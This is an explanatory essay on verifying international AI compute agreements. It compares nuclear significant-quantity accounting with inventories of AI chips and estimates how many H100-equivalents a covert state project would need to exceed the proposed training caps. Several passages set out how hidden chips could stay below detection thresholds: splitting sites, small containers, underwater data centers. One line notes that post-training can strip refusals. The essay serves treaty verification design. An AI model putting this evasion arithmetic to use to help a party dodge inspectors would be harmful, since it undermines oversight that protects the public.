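# Which dangerous activity should set the tolerance for unaccounted AI compute

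## What it means to tolerate unaccounted AI chips

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would cap how capable an AI system anyone may build, or how much computing power ("compute") anyone may use to build one. The parties would have to check on one another, and most of the detailed proposals rely on an inventory of AI chips, the specialized processors on which developers build and run these systems. Inspectors would record how many chips exist, where they are and who owns them, but they would not find every chip. Unaccounted compute consists of chips that exist or probably exist, but whose location and owner nobody can confirm from the inventory. The tolerance is the amount of unaccounted compute that the parties accept without treating it as a possible violation.

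No such agreement exists. The US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus reported in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentioned this, and Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. For now, the tolerance is a design problem, and mostly researchers at universities and think tanks are working on it.

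### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training is the search for good values for those numbers. To train a language model, a developer's software feeds it a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Each adjustment takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and AI chips are good at this because they do thousands at once.

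In pretraining, the first and usually broadest stage of training, a model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training is any further training of an existing model. It includes fine-tuning, which uses a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training can turn a general predictor of text into a capable programmer, and can also remove the refusals that the original developer put in.

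Inference is running a trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a user's question. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it also requires chips, and running more copies at once requires more chips.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run or change the models. Nobody can recall these open weights once people have downloaded them. Anyone with open or stolen weights has the product of a pretraining run without having done the run.

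Most of today's AI chips can do all of this work, so an inspector cannot tell from a count of missing chips whether their owner means to train a model or run one. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. The millions of existing chips could still do both for as long as they last.

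### Why inspectors would count chips, and why they would come up short

Chips are the one main ingredient of AI that can be physically guarded, since data and algorithms can be sent over a network and copied for free. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, builds its schemes around hardware for this reason. The supply chain is also concentrated, which makes chips easier to track. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The Dutch firm ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements or their verification, seven of which include a registry of chip locations.

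Inspectors could look for data centers instead of chips, since data centers are big and hot. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise focusing more on the chips, partly because secret data centers may be hard to find and partly because many small sites can increasingly work as one large one.

The number of unaccounted chips is the number manufactured minus the number located. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues draft a treaty under which verifiers would start with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records from the previous few years, then send inspectors to the sites identified in those records. They expect this to give some assurance even about classified government programs, which will probably have bought their chips through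 traceable channels at some point.

The two sides will not match, because nobody kept a register good enough for a treaty while companies were selling most of the existing stock, and some chips changed hands illegally. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a Georgetown University study, describes large-scale smuggling. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that the American agency that enforces export controls has trouble checking where exported chips end up because it lacks money and modern technology. The proposed Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced processors, as Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) explain in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*. In early December 2026 Congress was still considering location trackers for some chips, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation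 to rein in chip sales* (2026).

Searches from outside can find only some of the unaccounted chips. Koopmanschap and Barten read the evidence as showing that satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A determined state could also hide chips on the sea floor. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that housing the equivalent of 100,000 H100s there is technically feasible, but so expensive that it would suit only an operator who valued concealment above everything else.

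Gaps can also have innocent causes. A chip that burned out in 2025 and went to a scrapyard without paperwork looks the same in the ledger as a chip hidden in a bunker. Unaccounted compute is therefore a wider category than hidden compute, and a discrepancy alone doesn't prove that anyone has hidden chips.

The gap should grow slowly, if at all, once an agreement is running. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they only need to search for hidden chips that already existed when the agreement took effect. But that stock could be large. They estimate that on the order of a million chips worldwide are unaccounted for, and any that are hidden will remain part of the gap until they are found or break.

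### Tolerance and significant quantity

A percentage is not enough to determine how many unaccounted AI chips are too many. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in existence. Even an impressive inventory that located 99 percent of them would leave about 200,000 missing. Supporters of the inference-only plan estimate in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that training a model significantly beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The missing one percent might therefore be harmless, or it might be nearly enough for such a training run, depending on who has the chips and what they want to do with them.

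A tolerance of zero would not work, because every party would appear to be in breach from the first day and inspectors would lose credibility chasing scrapped chips. Leaving the number open until a discrepancy turns up would be worse, since each government would then argue for whatever figure suited it at the time.

The parties first need to estimate how large a diversion would matter. Nuclear inspectors call this amount a significant quantity, and in their field it is roughly the material needed for a first bomb. For AI, it would be the number of chips that, running for a given time, would let their owner do what the agreement exists to prevent. This quantity depends on facts about technology, and the parties' estimate could be wrong. They then choose the tolerance based on both the significant quantity and how good their inspectors are.

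The tolerance can differ from the significant quantity. Suppose that 50,000 H100s working for a year were a significant quantity, and that the count could be off by 20,000 in either direction. If the parties raised the alarm only at a measured gap of 50,000, a true gap of almost 70,000 could go undetected. Cautious parties would act at a measured gap of 30,000, because the true gap could then be 50,000. But suppose that the best available count leaves 200,000 chips unexplained for innocent reasons. A tolerance of 30,000 would then be unworkable. The parties would have to accept a tolerance above the significant quantity and rely on whistleblowers and spies to catch what the count misses, or not sign.

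Inspections cannot determine the significant quantity, however thorough they are. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if verifiers can prove that a developer used fewer than a given number of operations to train a model, a separate analysis is needed to show that the rule addresses the danger it is meant to prevent. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want warning to come "early", meaning before the cheating state has gained any meaningful advantage. That requirement is sensible, but someone still has to decide what counts as a meaningful advantage and how many chips it takes to get one.

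### From chips to work done

A single formula connects a pile of chips with what it can accomplish:

FLOP = chips × speed × utilization × time

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A chip's speed is the most operations it can do per second. Utilization is the share of that speed that a real job achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

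The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, is the customary yardstick. Its speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training, and 40 percent is a fair round figure for utilization in a large, well-run job. A year has 31,536,000 seconds. One H100 working for a year therefore does

1 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP.

This amount of work is an H100-year. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, roughly what the most powerful models of 2024 required according to Wasil and colleagues, takes about 790 H100-years (10^25 divided by 1.26 × 10^22). That is 790 chips running for a year, or about 9,500 for a month. The result depends on assumptions such as utilization. At 30 percent utilization, which an improvised secret site might struggle to reach, the same run needs about 1,060 H100-years.

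The sum counts other chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), or multiples of an H100's computing speed. A chip three times as fast counts as 3 H100e, so 1,000 missing chips of that type are a larger problem than 2,000 missing H100s. The conversion is rough because it ignores memory, which often limits inference more than speed does.

### Why the number needs a clock

The last term in the formula is a problem for any tolerance that counts only chips. A thousand hidden H100s running for ten years do 10,000 H100-years of work, or 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP, which is as much as ten thousand of them do in one year. An agreement that tolerates 1,000 missing chips and sets no other limit therefore allows the larger fleet's annual output, spread over ten years. That period is plausible, since supporters of the inference-only plan think their pause could last a decade or more.

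The two fleets are equal in arithmetic but not in practice. Few people would plan a single training run lasting ten years, because chips fail, better methods make the early work obsolete, and every additional year gives an accomplice another chance to talk. The parties still have to pick a period. It could be the interval between full recounts, if they trust each recount to find what the last one missed. If they expect the same chips to stay missing, it should be closer to the full length of the agreement.

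Some uses of AI chips depend on speed rather than total FLOP. A state that wants to run 10,000 copies of a model tonight can't make up for having too few chips by running them for longer. The four treaty proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that name limits all cap the total for a training run, at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and two of them also cap speed. One of those two, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets the limits at 10^27 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP per second. The speed limit corresponds to 10,000 H100s at full speed, which would take almost eight years to reach the total limit at 40 percent utilization. Baker and colleagues define the scope of their study by both chip count and duration, as thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

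### What the hidden chips might be for

The significant quantity depends on which activity the parties fear, and there are four main candidates. A covert project, meaning a secret AI program run by a party to the agreement, might repeat a frontier training run by pretraining a model as large as the best known ones. It might adapt an open or stolen model by post-training. It might run many copies of an existing model for misuse, such as cyberattacks or mass persuasion. Or it might use AI systems to do AI research. Readers of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040, have asked what would keep either government from running covert projects.

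The parties must also choose between an absolute and a catch-up standard of danger. An absolute standard sets the significant quantity by what the hidden chips could do, regardless of what anyone else has. A catch-up standard sets it by the chips a cheater would need to match or pass the frontier that the agreement has capped.

The calculations that follow make the simplifying assumption that a government can use all the hidden chips in its country together. This is plausible because, according to Scher and Thiergart, separate sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. In the 2025 version of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they add that a state with enough chips could probably hide each such site. Harack and colleagues also assume that training spread over many sites loses little efficiency, and they call this assumption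 pessimistic. In practice, rival agencies or smugglers outside the government's control might hold the chips, the connections might be too slow for joint training, and some chips counted as hidden will be scrap. The simplification therefore tends to overstate what a country could do with a given number of unaccounted chips. The calculations also cover one country at a time, so a worldwide estimate of missing chips is an upper limit on what any one government has hidden, and probably well above the actual number.

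## How nuclear safeguards chose the first bomb as their measure

The phrase "significant quantity" comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors audit stocks of plutonium and uranium to check that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines the phrase as the approximate amount of nuclear material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ..."

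The significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on the share of uranium-235, the variety that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium with a share of 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched, and its significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. Below 20 percent, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the owner would have to enrich the material further to make a bomb.

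*The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) traces the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures to a 1967 United Nations document. Expert advisers recommended the values to the agency with a state's first nuclear explosive in mind. The bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki contained 6.1 kg of plutonium. According to Cochran, officials usually assumed five or six kilograms for a simple bomb, and the agency added an allowance for metal lost in manufacture. A significant quantity is therefore larger than a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

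### How soon inspectors must notice a loss

Detecting a theft of 8 kg is of little use if the bomb is already finished. The IAEA therefore estimates a conversion time for each kind of material, the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes the state has already built the workshops, practiced on dummy parts, and assembled and tested everything except the nuclear components. It excludes the time needed to transport the material and put the bomb together.

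In the glossary's 2001 edition, the IAEA uses these estimates to set timeliness goals, the longest that a sudden loss should go unnoticed.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another compound | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
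| The same, in fuel that has been in a reactor | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency's detection deadlines only loosely match the time needed to make bomb parts from the most dangerous material. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have the parts ready about three weeks before the deadline for detecting the loss. The agency also accepts longer delays in countries where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material.

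A state could also take the material a little at a time. The IAEA therefore aims to rule out both the sudden removal of a significant quantity from a facility during the year and small removals that add up to one over a full accounting period. Frequent checks serve the first goal, but inspectors can detect slow removals only when they compare the facility's accounts with the material actually there.

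### From a quantity to an accounting rule

To account for the plutonium at a plant, inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what is still there. The result should be zero but never is, because every measurement has some error, so the inspectors must decide how large a shortfall is suspicious.

Call the typical size of the total error σ, the standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve and average out to zero, an honest plant will show a shortfall above 1.645σ only 5 percent of the time. Inspectors who accept 5 percent false alarms can set their alarm there. But a thief who takes exactly 1.645σ has an even chance of escaping, since the error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For inspectors to catch the thief 95 percent of the time, the true loss must exceed the alarm level by another 1.645σ:

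smallest loss reliably caught = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ.

The significant quantity determines how precise the accounts must be. To catch a loss of 8 kg reliably, σ can't be more than about 2.4 kg. The IAEA usually sets the false alarm rate at 5 percent or less. Where it wants a high probability of detection, it aims for 90 percent, which lowers the required ratio of the loss to σ to about 2.9. Where it accepts a low probability, it aims for only 20 percent.

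Cochran and Paine describe a small fuel plant that handles about 700 kg of plutonium a year. Each year about 15 kg more gets stuck in its sealed equipment, where the operators can measure it only to within about 10 percent. Suppose that 10 percent is one standard deviation and there are no other errors. After one year σ is 1.5 kg, and the smallest loss inspectors can reliably detect is 5 kg. After two years σ is 3 kg and the smallest detectable loss is 9.9 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. To prevent the detectable loss from exceeding a significant quantity, the plant would have to stop for a clean-out after about 19 months.

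The same arithmetic applies to chips. Suppose a country has chips worth 2 million H100e, and the count has a standard error of 1 percent, or 20,000. Inspectors would raise the alarm at a gap of about 33,000 and could reliably catch only a diversion of 66,000 or more. If the significant quantity were 50,000, they would need to cut the standard error to about 15,000.

The rule assumes that errors can go either way, as they do in weighing plutonium, but a chip scrapped without paperwork always looks missing. Before applying the rule, the parties would have to estimate these innocent losses and subtract them, and σ would have to include the uncertainty of that estimate.

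Large stocks are also harder to audit than small ones, because the error tends to grow with the stock while the dangerous amount stays the same. A plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a 1 percent error would have a σ of 80 kg. Inspectors could reliably catch only losses of about 264 kg or more, which is 33 significant quantities. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recounts that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote about the limits of accounting at such plants in 1990.

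Chips do have one advantage over plutonium powder, which is that each can carry a serial number. Inspectors can pick numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a formula for the number of chips they would have to check:

checks = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N),

where p is the desired chance of catching a violation, M the number of chips a violation requires and N the number on the register. If 10,000 of 2 million registered chips are gone, each draw has a 0.5 percent chance of hitting one, and about 460 draws give a 90 percent chance of hitting at least one. Baker uses a deliberately extreme stock of 2.5 billion chips and assumes that a violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. He gets 580,000 checks a year for the smaller violation and 58,000 for the larger. For comparison,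 he estimates that nuclear inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year, not counting 25,000 seals.

Neither method finds anything that was never recorded. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared sites, and in the years before 1991 Iraq came close to a bomb through a secret program, run partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. Baker found that in Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of secret facilities mainly from national intelligence agencies. Chips that disappeared before a register existed would pose the same problem.

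### The dispute over eight kilograms

Cochran and Paine, of the American environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council, thought the agency's figures were far too high. They estimated that the Nagasaki design would explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of TNT even with only 3 kg of plutonium. In a 1951 test, American designers got about the same force from 1 to 2 kg. The agency had set such methods aside as highly sophisticated and available only to states that already had nuclear weapons. Cochran and Paine replied that the key information had since become public.

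They also objected to the allowance for manufacturing losses, since a bomb-maker can recover much of the lost metal. They argued that the figure should, if anything, be below what a bomb needs, because a state could take a little material from each of several plants. They asked for an eightfold cut, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

The agency's head of safeguards replied in September 1994 that it had repeatedly reviewed the values, taking into account the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had never found enough reason to change them. He added that inspectors have some chance of catching a theft of any size. That is true, but the chance can be small. In a plant that just meets the 8 kg standard under the 3.3σ rule, the alarm threshold is 4 kg, so inspectors would catch a theft of 4 kg half the time and a theft of 1 kg about 11 percent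 of the time.

The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but that its member states set the benchmarks. He thought lower figures could easily double the $68 million the agency spent on inspections each year.

Carson Mark, who had led nuclear weapons design at Los Alamos, defended the standard for reasons other than cost. He agreed that experts could make a bomb with less material, but doubted that terrorists could, and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake." The physicist Richard Garwin wanted a figure of 4 kg or somewhat less.

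Cochran and Paine have the stronger technical argument, at least for states with capable engineers, since even the agency's spokesman conceded their main point. But they lost the political argument, and the 2022 glossary still uses the values they attacked. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. According to *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, much lower values could also change the estimated conversion times.

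The IAEA's difficulty comes partly from using one number for two purposes. Eight kilograms, the "significant quantity", is meant to estimate what a bomb takes, but it is also the working tolerance, since the agency treats an unexplained discrepancy of that size or more as a possible anomaly. When the agency lacks the budget for a stricter tolerance, it is under pressure to leave its estimate of the danger unchanged too. Designers of a chip agreement could avoid this by publishing the significant quantity and the tolerance separately, even if the tolerance is embarrassingly larger.

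### Whether AI chips meet the same conditions

Despite the arguments over it, the nuclear problem was fairly easy. Everyone agreed that the goal was to prevent a bomb, the physics of a chain reaction doesn't change, and 8 kg of plutonium could make a first bomb regardless of how many bombs a rival had. With AI chips, there is less agreement on what to prevent, the number needed for a dangerous activity is less stable, and the danger from a given number depends more on how many a rival has.

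Nuclear safeguards had an agreed endpoint, a bomb, but even that did not correspond to one exact amount of material. Cochran and Paine estimate that a bomb requires between 1 kg of plutonium, for a small explosion and a skilled designer, and 6 kg, for a large explosion and a less skilled designer. That is a sixfold range for a single purpose. Hidden chips have four candidate uses, and these may not require similar numbers of chips.

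Baker studies only rules on large-scale training, and he assumes a violation would use 10 to 100 times as much compute as PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. PaLM took about 6,000 chips two months to train, or 1,000 chip-years, so his range is 10,000 to 100,000 chip-years. He needed the figure to estimate the cost of inspections and did not derive it from any particular danger, so it would be a mistake to adopt it as a significant quantity. He also points out that governments negotiated nuclear inspections after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, while some of the risks from AI are still speculative, which makes it harder to agree on an endpoint.

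The conversion time also varies with the activity. If a forbidden training run takes the hidden chips a year, inspectors who find them after six months can still stop it. If the owner already has a dangerous model and only wants to run copies of it, the conversion time may be hours, and an annual count would come far too late. Chips also aren't used up as plutonium is in a bomb, so after the first training run they can start on another.

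Bomb designers learned to use less plutonium, but only down to a point. The 1951 test used 1 to 2 kg, and more than four decades later Cochran and Paine still put the practical minimum at about 1 kg. By contrast, the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as algorithms improve, so Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the limit regularly (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025).

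The International Atomic Energy Agency made its inspections much more thorough after Iraq but did not change its significant quantities. Baker found that safeguards changes requiring ratification by national legislatures took years longer than changes that needed only a majority vote, and fewer countries have adopted them. A chip agreement would therefore need to give somebody the power to lower the limit on unaccounted compute without a new treaty. Otherwise, a generous starting limit could last for decades while the amount of compute needed for a dangerous activity fell below it.

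The nuclear figure was also conveniently the same for every country, because it concerned a *first* bomb and the IAEA's rule against diverting nuclear material to weapons applies to states that have agreed not to have any. By contrast, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited the missiles and warheads they already had, one more weapon mattered much less than the balance between the two sides.

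Russia broke the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, but Baker thinks the United States probably found out before the violation gave Russia a substantial strategic advantage. Five years after the first American accusations, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the banned missiles, less than a fifteenth of the intermediate-range missiles that the Soviet Union had before the treaty. By the standard of a first bomb, 100 missiles would have been a disaster. An AI agreement between the United States and China would resemble the missile treaty in that both countries already have advanced models and large stocks of chips. The same number of hidden chips could be trivial or decisive depending on what the other side was still allowed to build, so the parties have to choose between an absolute and a catch-up standard.

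## Hidden chips used to repeat a frontier training run

Treaty drafters mostly have in mind the first candidate activity, repeating a frontier training run. Pretraining takes far more chips than adapting a finished model, so an inventory is more likely to reveal that they are missing.

Repeating a frontier training run is also the easiest candidate to quantify. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a database of more than 3,200 AI models that tracks their training compute. Secret cyberattacks and research programs leave no such record. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute limits to tests of finished models because tests can only find the dangers somebody thought to look for, while limits apply before a dangerous model exists. They accept that compute is only an indirect measure of risk.

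### What the proposed caps mean in chips

Koopmanschap and Barten list the caps in four proposals. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would both ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and require a license above 10^25. Koopmanschap and Barten list the fourth cap, from Al Ramiah and colleagues, as a ban above 10^25 FLOP, but Al Ramiah and colleagues give that figure as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

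The table shows how many H100e a covert project would need to reach each cap at 40 percent utilization. It also includes Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, whose training run is the largest with a published estimate.

| Training run | Total FLOP | H100e for six months | H100e for one year | H100e for three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 160 | 79 | 26 |
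| Cap of Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 1,600 | 790 | 260 |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 79,000 | 40,000 | 13,000 |
| Cap of Miotti and colleagues, and of Aguirre | 10^27 | 159,000 | 79,000 | 26,000 |

In a year, a covert project would need 79 H100s to reach the strictest cap and 79,000 to reach the loosest. At the price in the Scher draft, 79 H100s would have cost about $2.5 million in 2025. They would also be nearly impossible to find from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100 H100e fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning, and that a site with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

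An inventory would be little better at detecting such small numbers of chips. In the earlier example of a country with 2 million H100e, inspectors could reliably catch only a diversion of 66,000 or more. Just three entries in the table exceed that: a 10^27 run completed in six months or a year, and a run the size of Grok 4 completed in six months. The argument that pretraining is the activity most likely to be detected by an inventory therefore holds when the cap is loose and the cheater is in a hurry. With a cap of 10^24 or 10^25, the missing chips would fall within the inventory's margin of error.

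The proposal for the strictest cap calls verification practical partly because frontier development takes thousands of chips. That is true, but the cap is far below the frontier. As a second safeguard, the proposal would ban keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but several illegal clusters working together would be faster, and someone would still have to find them.

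The three-year column applies to a cheater willing to spend three years on one training run. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but sees economic reasons to keep them under about nine months, because a company that starts later with better chips and methods can often finish first. A 10^27 FLOP run completed in nine months takes about 106,000 H100e. However, a treaty that halted chip production and AI research would remove much of the reason to keep runs short, so the parties shouldn't assume that a covert project would keep to commercial schedules.

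The table's figures could also be off by a factor of about two, depending on how the chips are used. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes that a national project would train with 8-bit numbers, a less precise format that doubles the chips' speed. That would cut the 10^27 run to about 40,000 H100-years. But some of the chips that Chinese developers have used, such as Nvidia's H800, have the H100's speed but slower connections between chips, which could lower utilization. At 25 percent utilization, the same run would take 127,000 H100-years.

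### The largest known run

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 40,000 H100-years at 40 percent utilization. A more detailed Epoch estimate gives 246 million H100-hours, or about 28,000 H100-years. The two estimates agree if the chips ran at about 56 percent utilization, in which case the table overstates the requirement by about 40 percent. Both estimates are uncertain because they depend heavily on xAI's public statements, which Epoch describes as often vague.

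The same analysis estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Spread evenly over a year, that electricity is a constant draw of 35 megawatts. Satellites would detect this at a single site but could miss it if a state divided the chips among eight sites, though the chips would be missing from the inventory in both cases.

Grok 4's training run is no longer a good measure of the frontier. Epoch AI listed it as the largest known run in September 2026, more than a year after its release, but Epoch also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A year of growth at that rate would bring the largest run to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 200,000 H100-years.

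The best evidence of a larger run is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it its largest training run ever and said it had used more than 100,000 chips at a Texas site. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. OpenAI gave neither the number of operations nor the length of the run, so any total is guesswork. If each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s and utilization was 40 percent, three months of training would come to about 8 × 10^26 FLOP and six months to about 1.6 × 10^27.

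OpenAI may therefore already have passed the loosest proposed cap. As recently as September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative was asking forecasters, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Developers can pass a cap meant to stop the next generation of models before anybody signs the treaty. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

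### What the final run leaves out

The run that produces a finished model is the last step of a much longer effort. Developers first test methods on small models, then do larger rehearsals, often called derisking runs. Some runs fail, and companies never release some of the models they finish. Developers also use existing models to write training examples for the new one, and this inference also occupies chips.

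Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The OpenAI figure is for 2024, when the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, and covers the final runs of the models it released. Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of these two companies' final runs from the number of operations, the probable utilization and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

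A covert project that worked the same way would need about 10, 8 or 4.4 times as many chips as the final run alone. The next table gives the number of H100e for one year.

| Training run | Final run alone | With MiniMax's share | With Z.ai's share | With OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 350 | 640 | 830 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 3,500 | 6,400 | 8,300 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 40,000 | 175,000 | 322,000 | 413,000 |
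| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 351,000 | 645,000 | 826,000 |

Denain and Wu warn that their shares measure spending, and that research gets fewer operations per dollar because chips sit idle between experiments and during debugging. This matters little for an inventory, which counts idle chips too. Spending on rented chips is a better guide to how many chips a project occupies than the number of operations they perform.

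There are better reasons to distrust the multipliers. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12 percent. Each company's research budget also paid for several models and for ideas it might use later, whereas a covert project might want only one model.

Reinforcement learning needs separate treatment. Denain and Wu include it in the final run, but an estimate of pretraining alone would miss it. It also takes more chips than its share of the operations suggests, because the model spends much of the time producing attempts, and this inference has lower utilization. If half of a run's operations were reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization and the rest ran at 40 percent, the project would need 2.5 times as many H100-years as it would at 40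 percent throughout.

Leading developers have research fleets of this size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, though the figure could be from 1.25 to 2.2 million. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and development. That suggests a research fleet of about 870,000 H100e, 22 times the number needed to complete a final training run the size of Grok 4's in a year.

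But someone repeating a run should not need all the experiments that led to it. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can learn from publications, rumors and the leaders' own models. MiniMax fits this pattern. The American developer Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train its own. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. Another Epoch AI analysis presents a more skeptical view, because both Chinese companies still spent much more on experiments than on final runs.

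A government could be much better placed than MiniMax. If a company in its own country did the original run, the government could get the code, the data and the engineers, and would know which experiments had failed. It could also do some of the remaining experiments openly. Under the proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, a run below 10^25 FLOP wouldn't need a license. Only the final run would then need hidden chips. Cautious parties should therefore base the significant quantity on the final run alone, and treat the larger numbers as what a less well-prepared cheater would need.

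### Breaking the cap, matching the frontier and passing it

How many chips a cheater needs also depends on its goal. The least ambitious goal is to break the cap by any margin, and the first table shows how many chips that takes. Breaking a speed limit can take fewer chips than breaking the cap. A hidden cluster of slightly more than 10,000 H100s would violate the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* on the day it started up. Aguirre's speed limit, which Koopmanschap and Barten give as 10^20 FLOP per second, allows 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would reach his cap of 10^27 FLOP in about nine and a half months.

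Breaking a cap isn't necessarily dangerous. The Scher draft gives estimates of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which have open weights. A project that secretly trained a model with just over 10^24 FLOP would probably produce one weaker than those anyone can download for free, unless it had better methods. Setting the significant quantity at 79 H100e would therefore do more to enforce the treaty's cap than to keep people safe.

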